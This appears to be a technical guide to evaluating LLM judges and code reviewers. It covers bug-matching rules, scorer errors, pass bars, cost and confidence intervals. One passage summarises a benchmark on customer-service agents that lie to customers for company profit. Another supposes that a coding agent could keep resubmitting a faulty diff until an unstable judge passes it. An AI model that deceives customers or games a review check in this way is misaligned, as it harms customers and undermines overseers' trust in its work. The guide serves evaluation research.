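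Models often reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that label functions as vulnerable to attack, and found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts came from hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. This category is broader, because an unverifiable claim may still be true. Missing context is one cause of bad reasoning. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes a model that blames the wrong code in a vulnerable function and gets full credit because the label matches.

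The location rule can also mislead. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored five models' comments on 200 pull requests both by location and by meaning. To match by meaning, a comment had to overlap the recorded lines and make the same point. Without retrieved code, GPT-5.2 found 73.9% of the recorded issues by location but only 47.1% by meaning. The choice of rule also changed how some systems ranked. When the models ran inside Claude Code, an agent that can search the repository, DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet by location (14.2% against 13.2%), but Claude found about twice as many issues by meaning (10.1% against 4.8%).

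So the explanation rule is the best default. A finding should count as a hit if it names the wrong behaviour and the code or condition that causes it, clearly enough for an engineer to reproduce the fault. It doesn't have to suggest the right repair, and it may point to a different line, such as the place where the checkout page calls the function. The verdict rule is still somewhat useful for judges that block merges, because even the crash reply would stop the faulty diff. But an engineer who sees that empty orders work fine may force the merge anyway.

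A judge should also get credit for each bug only once, or it could report the boundary error three times and score three hits. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a test with planted errors, follows this rule. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) does too, pairing each model comment with at most one human comment and vice versa.

### Five ways to match a finding to a bug

| Method | Strength | Typical error |
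|---|---|---|
| Line overlap | Cheap and repeatable | Accepts a wrong reason on the right line; rejects a correct finding attached to another line |
| Text similarity | Cheap and repeatable | Rejects the same point in different words |
| Human reader | Can check the claim against the code | Slow, and experts disagree about borderline comments |
| Second model | Copes with different wording at low cost | Accepts comments that are only loosely related to the bug |
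| Executable test | Checks what the program does | Depends on the agent that makes the repair, and may reject a valid repair |

Text similarity is the weakest of the five. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Python library for Telegram bots. A human reviewer warned that the input `[1]` would make a function raise an exception, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave the same warning about the same input. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two comments scored 0 on BLEU-4, which counts shared word sequences, and 55 on a measure that compares numerical representations of their meaning. Text similarity can also easily match comments that contradict each other, since "orders of ten items should get the discount" and "orders of ten items should not get the discount" share nearly all their words.

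Human readers do better, but one is not enough, because experts disagree. For the second version of their benchmark, Pereira and colleagues asked three expert developers to label the same 60 review comments. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the scoring models, matched the experts' majority label on 71.7% of the comments.

A narrower question makes the scorer's job easier. In Yang and colleagues' samples, models and people agreed closely when they only had to decide whether a finding matched the known bug, which is much the same question that CriticGPT's contractors answered. The question's wording also matters. Under the scoring prompt in the first version of CR-Bench, a comment counts if it "identifies or relates to the same issue", so a scorer could accept the vague reply about edge cases, which arguably relates to the boundary error.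 *iCodeReviewer* has a separate class for comments that raise a related concern but aren't accurate or specific enough. A team that records such comments separately can decide later whether they deserve credit.

### Turning review comments into tests

A test can evaluate a comment only indirectly, by checking code that someone has revised in response to it. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues took this approach in their benchmark, c-CRAB, which began with 1,313 human comments on 671 pull requests.

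1. GPT-5.2 removed conversation and anything that a test could not check, which left 595 comments.
2. GPT-5.2 then had up to three attempts per comment to write a test that failed on the code under review and passed once the author had dealt with the comment. This worked for 481.
3. A coding agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, tried to fix the code using the human comment, without seeing the test. It succeeded for 234 comments on 184 pull requests, and these became the benchmark.

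Each review tool was scored by giving its comments to the same coding agent, letting the agent revise the code, and running the tests. The revised code passed 32.1% of the tests with comments from Claude Code's reviewer, 24.8% with Devin's, 23.1% with the open-source PR-Agent's and 20.1% with Codex's. Of the 234 tests, 97 (41.5%) passed with comments from at least one of the four tools.

That 41.5% is not the share of bugs that model reviewers find, because many of the human comments concern design, documentation or maintainability, and 192 of the 234 tests inspect the source text instead of running the program. Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 38.1% of the 42 tests that run the program, so Claude Code's entire 28-test lead over Codex comes from the tests that inspect text.

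The 41.5% score is for four tools combined, not for any single reviewer a team could install. Together the tools wrote about 19 comments per pull request, and the score doesn't measure how many of those comments were wrong. Two annotators judged 77 of 92 sampled comments useful (84%), though the sample came from only six pull requests. The human score of 100% isn't a fair comparison, because Zhang, Ruan and colleagues kept only the human comments that had already led the agent to a passing repair. The tools date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

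A test can fail even when the judge found the bug. In one pull request, a human reviewer asked for a `TextField` in place of a field limited to 200 characters. Claude Code warned about the same limit but suggested raising it to 400. The revised code failed because the test checks the source for `TextField`. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, since the higher limit doesn't solve the underlying problem. But a team that only wants to know whether the judge found the bug would be wrong to count this as a miss.

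Results can also overrate a judge. A capable agent that receives the false crash reply about the discount diff will reread the comparison and may well notice that it should be `>=`. If it does, the hidden test passes and the judge gets credit for a false comment. To catch this, a team can ask the agent to revise the same diff without a review, and credit the judge only for tests that fail in that control run. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues report no such control.

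### When a judge finds a real bug that nobody recorded

Most test diffs have one recorded bug and an unknown number of others. Scores then depend heavily on how the team counts findings that match nothing on the list. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, the first version of their benchmark, had a model sort every comment into one of three groups: hits on the known bug (*H*), other valid suggestions (*S*) and noise (*N*). They then computed:

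precision = *H* / (*H* + *S* + *N*)

usefulness rate = (*H* + *S*) / (*H* + *S* + *N*)

signal-to-noise ratio = (*H* + *S*) / *N*

If *u* is the usefulness rate, the signal-to-noise ratio is *u* / (1 − *u*), so it adds no information beyond *u*. An agent that reads the diff once was compared with a *Reflexion* agent, which goes back over its own review. The Reflexion agent was prompted to look for missed bugs and to keep an issue when in doubt.

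| Agent | Detection rate | Precision | Usefulness rate | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| Reflexion, GPT-5.2 | 32.8% | 5.1% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| Single pass, GPT-5-mini | 18.4% | 3.5% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| Reflexion, GPT-5-mini | 27.6% | 3.2% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

Reflexion found more of the known bugs with both models. With GPT-5.2 it also had higher precision but a lower usefulness rate, so which agent is better depends on whether valid suggestions count as errors or successes. Neither precision nor the usefulness rate gives the share of comments that describe real bugs, because valid suggestions include both style remarks and unrecorded bugs.

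In the first version of their paper, Pereira and colleagues concluded that when agents find more bugs, their comments become less useful. The second version, which used four models and three scorers, contradicts this. In it, Reflexion raised both the detection rate and the average usefulness rate for every model. The trade-off may have come from the first version's prompts or scoring, and is not a general property of agents that revise their own reviews.

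Other projects handle unmatched findings differently. *When Does a Second Model Help?* counts them all as false positives, even those that correctly identify an older defect. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) doesn't report precision, because a comment outside the reference list may still be valid. This avoids a misleading number but leaves a team with no measure of noise. *SWE-PRBench* labels correct observations that no human reviewer had made as "plausible" and doesn't penalise them.

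The strict rule can be badly wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) studied a different kind of judging, in which judges checked answers to questions about documents and some answers repeated a planted false claim. Human reviewers examined 25 cases in which a judge had objected to an answer without the planted claim, and found no genuine false alarms. The judge had found another real error in 22 cases, two cases were mistakes in the labels, and one was unclear.

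AACR-Bench tries to complete the list beforehand. It started with 391 issues from human review threads. Six models then reviewed the same pull requests, and about 80 engineers checked 2,145 of their comments. At least two engineers labelled each comment independently, and a core team of six settled disagreements. This added 1,114 issues, for a total of 1,505.

Even this list is probably far from complete. Of its issues, 1,027 were each found by only one of the six models, and just 118 were found by two or more. A seventh model would therefore probably find many real issues that aren't on the list, and the scoring would count them as errors. All five models in the main comparison helped write the list, which gives them an advantage over any later candidate.

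Engineers' checks don't remove every mistake either. Zhang, Yu and colleagues present one of Claude's comments as an example of an incorrect review, but the comment looks correct. The code calls Python's `find` to see whether a column type contains "cha", apparently to detect character columns. Claude objected that `find` returns −1 when the text is absent, which Python treats as true, and 0 when the text comes first, which Python treats as false. Python does work that way, so the type `char` fails the check and `integer` passes it.

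This example shows how much the choice of list can change the scores. Three judges review 50 diffs that each contain one recorded bug.

- Judge A makes 60 findings: 40 recorded bugs, 12 real bugs that nobody had recorded, and 8 false claims.
- Judge B makes 45 findings: 35 recorded bugs, 2 unrecorded ones (one of which A also found), and 8 false claims.
- Judge C, tested a month later, makes 54 findings: 38 recorded bugs, 3 of the bugs that A had added, 7 new ones, and 6 false claims.

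Each cell gives the detection rate and then the precision.

| | Original list (50 bugs) | After checking A and B (63 bugs) | After checking C too (70 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80%, 67% | 83%, 87% | 74%, 87% |
| Judge B | 70%, 78% | 59%, 82% | 53%, 82% |
| Judge C | 76%, 70% | 65%, 76% | 69%, 89% |

On the original bug list, A has the worst precision because it found the most unrecorded bugs. Adding those bugs to the list corrects A's precision but lowers B's detection rate from 70% to 59%, though B's reviews haven't changed. If the team then scores C against the longer list, C has the worst precision of the three until the team checks its new findings, and the best afterwards.

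The team can solve this by using different evidence for the two rates. It calculates the detection rate only from the 50 bugs it recorded before any judge ran, so no candidate can influence the list. For precision, an engineer checks every candidate's unmatched findings blind, just as with objections to clean fixtures. After 46 checks, A has a detection rate of 80% and a precision of 87%, B has 70% and 82%, and C has 76% and 89%. If there are too many findings to check, the engineer can check a random sample from each candidate. The engineer should distinguish real bugs from true but trivial remarks, or a judge could improve its precision by adding harmless advice. The team can add newly found bugs to the next version of the test, but should note which judge found each one, since they will favour that judge.

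### Who checks the scorer?

When a model decides whether a judge found the bug, that model's errors affect the judge's score. A third model could check the scorer, but then someone would have to check the third model. Projects stop checking at different points. Apollo Research used model-made labels in its own judge tests, while DashBench uses adjudicated labels.

Running the same model repeatedly doesn't remove the need for an outside check. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model label defects in pull requests that went through several rounds of review. They ran the labelling three times and kept only the tasks on which all three runs agreed. This removes random slips but not mistakes the model makes every time. Six experienced developers then checked the remaining labels.

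Running code can give an answer that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), which concerns patches and not reviews, used test scripts to measure a model scorer's mistakes. The scorer passed bad patches at a rate of 14.3% without a reference solution and 8.7% with one, and it almost never failed a good patch. On tasks where the agent had to write tests, it passed bad patches at a rate of about 35% with or without the reference. Showing the scorer the recorded answer therefore helps, but sometimes not enough. The scripts can also be wrong. In one Django task, the script gave zero to a patch that *SWE-Cycle* treats as correct.

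Simple automated checks can also catch some false explanations. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* presents an auditor that compares a model's explanation with the source code, mostly using fixed syntactic rules. The auditor caught 87% of the reasoning errors that an ordinary model judge had missed.

For everything that a program can't check, people need to read a random sample of the scorer's decisions, including both replies it accepted and replies it rejected. The sample provides two numbers: *s*, the share of true hits that the scorer accepts, and *a*, the share of misses that it wrongly accepts. If *h* is the judge's true detection rate, then

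measured detection rate = *s·h* + *a*·(1 − *h*),

and the team can solve for the true rate:

*h* = (measured rate − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

With *s* = 95% and *a* = 25%, a judge that finds 40% of the bugs scores 53% and one that finds 60% scores 67%, so the lenient scorer shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 14.

It can also reverse the order of two judges, because *a* depends on what a judge does when it misses a bug. A judge that reports nothing in that case has an *a* of zero, since the scorer has nothing to accept, and with a true rate of 60% it scores 57%. A judge that adds a vague warning to every review may have an *a* of 25%, and would then score 60% with a true rate of only 50%. The team therefore has to estimate *a* separately for each candidate.

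A scorer can also be tested before it is used. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes testing a scorer on 12 control variants, fixed in advance, that it was supposed to reject. It rejected all 12 and made no false rejections. The four replies to the discount diff would work as similar controls. A scorer that follows the explanation rule should accept the boundary reply and reject the other three.

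## Pass bars beyond the detection rate

A judge that objects to every diff has a perfect detection rate but is useless. A team that ranked candidates by detection rate alone would put this judge first and favour other candidates that behaved similarly.

A team also needs requirements on measures other than the detection rate. A *pass bar* is a minimum or maximum value, fixed before the test, that a candidate must meet on one measure. The team sets a bar for each measure it cares about, and a candidate must meet all of them. The team could instead add the measures into a weighted score and favour the candidate with the highest total, but then a very good result on one measure can make up for an unacceptable result on another.

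### An invented example

In this invented example, a team tests three new judges (not the earlier A, B and C) on 40 buggy and 40 clean fixtures, then runs all 80 again to see how often each judge changes its verdict. To pass, a judge needs a detection rate of at least 80%, a false alarm rate of at most 10%, and changed verdicts on at most 5% of the fixtures.

| | Bugs found (of 40) | False alarms (of 40) | Changed verdicts (of 80) | Result |
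|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 38 (95%) | 14 (35%) | 2 (2.5%) | fails on false alarms |
| Judge B | 34 (85%) | 3 (7.5%) | 2 (2.5%) | passes |
| Judge C | 35 (87.5%) | 2 (5%) | 9 (11.3%) | fails on changed verdicts |

Only B passes, though it found the fewest bugs. If the team had used a weighted score instead, with 70% of the weight on detection, 20% on avoiding false alarms and 10% on keeping the same verdict, A would have scored 89.3, C 89.1 and B 87.8. A would have won despite wrongly flagging 14 of 40 clean changes, and B would have come last. Equal weights would have put B first, so the result depends on the weights, which are easy to adjust once somebody has seen the scores. Bars are easy to adjust too, so the team has to set them before anyone sees the scores. A few results can also decide whether a judge passes. With only 40 clean fixtures, two more false alarms would have failed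 B.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which an average hid the same kind of failure. Three Claude models reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Haiku 5.5 caught eight more of the wrong patches at medium effort than at low effort, but it also wrongly rejected 7 of the 35 correct patches, up from 2. The average of the two success rates (wrong patches rejected and correct patches accepted) barely changed, from 0.581 to 0.582.

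Limits on false alarms did show the change. Shen and colleagues allowed a model at medium effort to reject at most six correct patches, including at most four that it had accepted at high effort. Haiku rejected seven, five of which it had accepted at high effort. They had publicly registered these limits in advance only for the largest model, Opus 5.5, and applied them to Haiku afterwards. They had set the limits for 30 correct patches and kept them when a recheck of the labels raised that number to 35, to avoid changing thresholds after the results were in.

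### Measuring the errors

A single detection rate gives a misspelt log message the same weight as a security hole. B missed six of the 40 bugs. If eight of the 40 were critical and all six misses were among them, B would have found only 25% of the critical bugs and still scored 85%. The team should calculate a separate rate, with its own bar, for the bugs it most wants to stop. A bar for "critical or high" bugs uses more reliable labels than a bar for "critical" bugs alone.

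What counts as a false alarm depends on the judge's job. If the judge blocks merges, a false alarm is a blocked clean diff, and a harmless suggestion attached to an approval doesn't count. If it comments for a human reviewer, any comment that wrongly claims a fault counts, because someone has to read it. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to list everything else as feedback. Under those instructions, Opus 5.5 rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every effort level. Most of the false alarms across the three models were about behaviour also present in Django's official fix, which the maintainers had accepted.

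False alarms also depend on the prompt. Jin and Chen found that models rejected a substantial share of correct code even when the prompt only asked whether it met the requirements. The problem became severe with more elaborate prompts, such as those that also asked for an explanation.

Precision depends on the share of diffs that are buggy, so a bar on precision should assume the share the team expects in daily work. On the test set, 73% of A's objections and 92% of B's are to diffs with a bug. If only one diff in ten is buggy, those figures fall to 23% and 56%.

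Code reviewers rarely have both high detection and high precision. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) presents a review tool of the same name and compares it with general coding agents. Claude Code running on Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max had the highest detection rates, finding 23–29% of the known issues, but only 7–8% of its comments matched a known issue. The tool's configurations found 12–20% of the issues, with a precision of 25–38%. At a precision of 7.5%, an engineer reads about 13 comments for each one that matches a known issue, though some of the other 12 may be valid.

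A team can also raise precision by deleting findings, without improving the judge. *We Fixed the Scorer First* points out that a filter that removes mostly wrong findings raises precision, but the report doesn't show how many correct findings it also removed. Suppose 40 of a judge's 60 findings are correct, a precision of 67%. A filter then removes 20 findings, six of them correct. Precision rises to 34 out of 40, or 85%, but six real bugs are lost. A detection bar catches this only if the team measures detection after filtering. In daily work, the team can log the deleted findings and check a sample.

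Two other measures show how much a judge gives developers to read, without requiring anyone to decide whether an unmatched finding is false. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) counts the findings per change. It also reports Hit@1, the share of buggy changes for which the first finding names the known bug. Hit@1 represents what a developer would see by reading only the top comment.

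The balance between the two errors matters most when a judge grades work, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. In the invented example, 40 of the 80 diffs are sound. B passes 43 diffs (37 clean ones and six with missed bugs), so its total is nearly right. A passes only 28, which would make the author model look much worse than it is.

Some judges, though, should be much stricter about one kind of error than the other. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether a model has correctly combined two conflicting edits. On 292 resolutions labelled by people, the judge accepted none of the bad ones and only 64.6% of the good ones, rejecting 64. The paper treats false acceptance as the fatal error because it would inflate every success rate measured with the judge. A judge that errs only by being too strict still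 gives a useful lower bound on the success rate. But the judge may accept bad resolutions elsewhere. On a separate sample of 20 conflicts, a variant of it accepted two of the four bad resolutions.

### Repeated runs, output format and explanations

*Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of models that judge code, describes a way to check whether a judge repeats its verdicts. The judge sees each case twice, with the same rubric and prompt, in separate sessions that share no context. The *consistency rate* is the share of cases that get the same decision both times.

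Two runs will miss many unstable verdicts. If a judge objects to a diff with probability *p*, the chance that two runs disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. So C's nine changed verdicts suggest that at least about 18 of the 80 diffs have unstable verdicts. If *p* is one half, the chance of seeing a change rises from 50% with two runs to 75% with three, so a bar on changed verdicts has to include the number of runs.

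Unstable verdicts do the most harm when the judge can block merges. If the judge passes a certain faulty diff half the time, an author who resubmits that diff unchanged has an 87.5% chance of getting it through within three attempts. An automated coding agent might resubmit this way without anyone noticing.

A consistent judge may still be a bad one, since a judge that objects to every diff gives the same verdict on every run. A judge can also repeat its verdict for different reasons. It might name the boundary error in the discount diff on one run and object to negative quantities on the next. So the team should also count how often both runs name the known bug.

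A program usually has to read the verdict, so the judge's output has to follow a fixed format. In the Django experiment, Opus 5.5 produced no malformed verdicts in 270 reviews, Sonnet 5.5 produced ten and Haiku 5.5 produced five. Shen and colleagues treated a malformed verdict as a refusal to accept the patch, so it counts as a detection when the patch is wrong and as a false alarm when the patch is correct. By contrast, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* counts a bug as missed if the agent returns nothing or stops with an error. The test should use the same rule as the production system, and the team should report the number of malformed outputs separately because the error rates alone don't show it.

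The explanation should also support the verdict. A judge can describe a serious bug and then pass the diff, or object and list only trivial problems. To measure this, the team can show a reader the findings without the verdict, ask which verdict they imply, and count the mismatches. This count doesn't measure whether the findings are true, since an explanation can fit the verdict when both are wrong. A team can remove most mismatches by having the judge report only findings and their severity, then using a fixed rule like Cloudflare's to determine the verdict.

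### Cost and delay

The cost of a review should include retries and any sub-agents, and the delay should cover the slowest reviews as well as the typical one. Cost and delay need separate bars because a cheap judge can be slow. In the Django experiment, Haiku 5.5 at high effort cost $0.0078 per review, about 8% of the $0.0946 for Opus 5.5 at medium effort. But its median review took 59 seconds, compared with 39 for Opus.

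The price of a review matters less than the price of each extra wrong patch it catches. When Shen and colleagues raised Opus from low to medium effort, it caught 11 more wrong patches, at $0.41 each. At high effort it caught only one more than at medium, for $2.30. Even that is cheap if the patch would have taken up an hour of an engineer's time.

It isn't clear in general what the extra effort improves. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught a large share of known serious issues with little computation, and that more computation mainly reduced false alarms. In the Django experiment, the models caught more wrong patches with more effort, while false alarms hardly changed for Opus and Sonnet. The choice of bugs may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's test used issues that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, so a model could find all of them.

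### Three selections from outside code review

Three research groups have described how they chose a judge using more than one measure. None of their judges reviewed code, but a team could use the same methods to choose a code reviewer.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether customer-service agents lie about what a customer is owed when the company would profit from the lie. A judge reads each conversation and decides whether the agent lied. Two people labelled 60 conversations, 30 for developing the judge's prompt and 30 held back until the prompt was final. On each set, a candidate judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 with the human labels and a "false-positive rate" of at most 15%. The latter name is misleading, because the figure is the share of the judge's accusations that the human labels contradicted, which is one minus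 precision.

| Judge | Kappa, development set | Kappa, held-out set | Kappa, both together | Accusations rejected | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 9.3% | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 2.4% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 2.6% | no |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.0% | no |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 11.0% | no |

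All five would have passed if the bars had applied to the two sets together. Three failed only because of their kappa on the development set, including Gemini, which agreed perfectly with the human labels on the held-out set. Requiring a pass on both sets protects against one lucky result, but a few disagreements can decide the outcome when a set has only 30 items. Each candidate later regraded a larger collection of conversations. Of the three that failed, Gemini and DeepSeek gave results about as close to GPT-5.1's as those of Haiku, which had passed. Only the third, GPT-5.4 mini, stood out, differing from GPT-5.1 by an average of 27 percentage points on how often customers noticed a lie.

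GPT-5.1 became the judge for the benchmark, although Haiku had better agreement and fewer rejected accusations. In its favour, GPT-5.1 always produced valid output, whereas 1.7% of Haiku's output was malformed. The scoring program counted malformed output as "no lie", so each failure made the agents look more honest. In the larger regrading, leaving out Haiku's malformed output narrowed the average gap between the two judges' deception rates from 6.8 to 5.4 percentage points.

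Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose the judge for *Legal Research Bench* for a different reason. The judge marks answers to legal questions against about nine criteria per question, and an answer is correct only if it meets all of them. Three attorneys and three candidate judges each marked the same 341 criteria. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of them, and Gemini had a slightly higher kappa (0.726 against 0.715).

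They chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced. It wrongly passed 5.6% of the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%, while Gemini wrongly passed 2.9% and wrongly failed 9.7%. As a result, GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of the criteria, close to the attorneys' 67.7%, and Gemini passed 61.0%. An answer fails if it fails any one criterion, so a judge that leans towards failing criteria can fail far too many answers.

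These error figures are shares of all 341 criteria and add up to the total disagreement. Of the criteria that the attorneys failed, GPT-5.4 wrongly passed about 17% and Gemini about 9%. A team that wants to stop faulty work therefore has good reason to prefer Gemini, even though it wrongly fails more good work (14% against 10%).

GPT-5.4's balance also depends on the answers it marks. If the same rates held for a weak model that met only 40% of the criteria, GPT-5.4 would overstate that model's pass rate by about six percentage points, while Gemini would be almost exactly right. GPT-5.4 was still a reasonable choice for this benchmark, whose models earned between 68% and 86% of the available marks.

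Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) considered stability and cost as well as accuracy when they chose a judge for *L2-Bench*, a benchmark from Oxford University Press for language-teaching tasks. They compared nine combinations of model and prompt with practitioners' marks. DeepSeek V3.2 had the best F1, at 0.942, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 0.936. They chose Sonnet because it gave the same verdict in all three runs on each of 76 criteria, whereas DeepSeek did so on 94.7%. Both were affordable, at about $0.003 per task for Sonnet and $0.002 for DeepSeek. The stability test covered only five tasks, and the gap between the two models was four criteria. That is enough to break a near tie in accuracy, but it doesn't show that Sonnet is stable in general.

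The prompt affected stability more than the choice between these two models did. When the prompt asked for a written critique before the verdict, Sonnet's stability fell from 100% to 92.1% and DeepSeek's from 94.7% to 80.3%. A code reviewer has to describe what it finds, so a team should test the reviewer's stability with the descriptions included.

Edgell and colleagues also set a target for the judge to detect at least 80% of failures, because a poor answer that passes may reach learners, while human review will catch a good answer that fails. The chosen judge probably missed this target narrowly, detecting about 78% of failures. Its published recall of 0.938 probably measures the share of met criteria that it passed, not the share of failures that it detected. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 77% of the criteria were in the positive class, and those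 were probably the criteria that the answers met, since practitioners passed most criteria.

### Where a bar should come from

Many pass bars are round numbers. A kappa of 0.70 falls in the range that researchers conventionally call "substantial", but that label doesn't reflect how serious an error would be. Edgell and colleagues themselves warn against using such thresholds dogmatically.

Human performance is a better starting point, if the comparison is fair. In the legal study, pairs of attorneys agreed with an average kappa of 0.644, and all three candidate judges scored higher. But the judges' kappas measure agreement with the attorneys' majority. As Edgell and colleagues note about their own data, agreement with a majority is automatically higher than agreement between individuals, because a majority vote removes some of each person's mistakes. A fairer test would compare each attorney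 and each judge with the majority of the other attorneys.

The most useful bars come from the costs of the errors. Trębacz and colleagues say that a reviewer should report a finding only if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

value = P(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − P(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm).

Suppose that finding the discount bug in review saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the comment has a 50% chance of being correct, its value is 0.5 × 60 − 5 − 0.5 × 10, a gain of 20 minutes. Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which the comment is worth making:

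P(correct) = (*C*(checking) + *C*(false alarm)) / (*C*(saved) + *C*(false alarm)) = 15 / 70, or about 21%.

If the same finding blocks a merge, a false alarm holds up a colleague's work and costs 90 minutes. The value at 50% becomes a loss of 20 minutes, and the break-even probability rises to 95 / 150, or about 63%. The team can use this threshold to set a bar on false alarms. If one diff in ten is buggy and the judge finds 80% of the bugs, a precision of 63% requires a false alarm rate of at most about 5%.

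Counting time this way would change the result of the invented example. B clears the round 10% bar, but its precision at the same base rate is 56%, so it would lose the team time as a blocking judge. A's precision of 23% is just high enough to make it worth having as a commenter. That is hard to believe, because people would probably stop reading comments that are wrong three times out of four. The formula leaves out this loss of trust because it values each finding separately. It also has no penalty for missed bugs, so a judge that never reports anything scores zero, which is better than the score of a judge that loses time. The team therefore still needs a bar on detection.

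The inputs are also hard to estimate. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to assess a comment on code that isn't theirs. More than once, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found out only after an hour of digging that it was right. If checking takes an hour, the comment in the example can at best break even. A correct remark about style can also have negative value, since it may save less time than it takes to read.

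Other developers weigh the two errors the opposite way. *We Fixed the Scorer First* quotes the filter prompt of a production review tool, which describes the loss from keeping a wrong comment as "a few seconds of attention". Removing a correct comment destroys a real finding without anyone knowing. If recognising a wrong comment really takes seconds, even comments that are usually wrong are worth keeping. Much of the disagreement is about how long this takes, which a team can time on its own code.

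Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI argue that engineers bypass a slow or noisy tool, so they chose precision, accepting slightly lower detection in return for comments that people would trust. In December 2025, they reported that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. The author changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests and 52.7% of comments overall.

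These figures don't measure precision directly, because an author can ignore a correct comment or change the code after a wrong one. They also don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. But if about half the comments were correct, then under the invented costs they would be well worth posting as comments but not worth using to block changes. That fits OpenAI's advice to treat the reviewer as a support tool rather than a guarantee of safety.

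OpenAI wants a very different judge during training, when automated checks score the code a model writes. For training, Trębacz and colleagues prioritise catching as many mistakes as possible and accept over-sensitive checks. These checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer often works from incomplete requirements, and if it guesses the author's intentions wrongly, it raises a false alarm that someone has to deal with. Trębacz and colleagues warn that one verifier for both purposes could fail at both. False alarms can also do harm in training, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check may start to write overly cautious or stylised code.

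The same model can sometimes meet either set of bars with different instructions. OpenAI could steer its reviewer from reporting only the most critical and certain issues to reporting as many as possible, and each step toward more reports raised detection and lowered precision. The team has to test each setting against the bars for its own job.

Every candidate might also fail. In the Django experiment, all nine combinations of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, so none would clear an 80% detection bar. Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting is a strong gate, although Trust My Bot, the company where two of the three work, has a model review every push of new code before it goes through. For 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the label may be too harsh, because the task may not require what the stricter test checks. If no judge passes, a team can keep human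 approval before each merge and retest the same judges as commenters, with bars that suit that job. It shouldn't lower the original bar just to make a judge pass.

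## How many test diffs a pass bar needs

In the invented example, judge B passed by finding 34 of 40 bugs and wrongly flagging 3 of 40 clean diffs. On a different set of 80 fixtures, its scores would probably have been slightly different. The team wants to know the judge's *true rates*, the rates it would reach over an endless supply of similar diffs. The 80 fixtures are only a small sample of that supply.

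### What a score on 40 fixtures proves

A *95% confidence interval* is a range of true rates that fit the observed score. One way to find it is to try possible true rates and rule out those that make the score very unlikely. If B's true detection rate were 70%, it would find 34 or more of 40 bugs in only about 2% of tests. If the rate were 94%, it would find 34 or fewer in about 3%. The interval therefore runs from roughly 70% to 94%, and B's true rate may well be below the 80% bar that it passed. For 3 false alarms in 40, the interval is roughly 2% to 20%, so B's true false alarm rate could be twice the 10% limit.

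The 95% describes the method, not one particular interval. If the team repeated the test many times with new fixtures, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The usual shortcut, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. For B's false alarms, it gives an interval from −1% to 16%. For a judge with no false alarms, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the team were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. B's figures above come from the "exact" (Clopper-Pearson) method, which they consider slightly too cautious. Wilson gives 71% to 93% and 3% to 20%, so the choice hardly matters here. Both are in SciPy, a free Python library:

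```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(34, 40).proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact")            # 0.70 to 0.94
binomtest(0, 20, alternative="less").proportion_ci(0.95)         # 0 to 0.14
```

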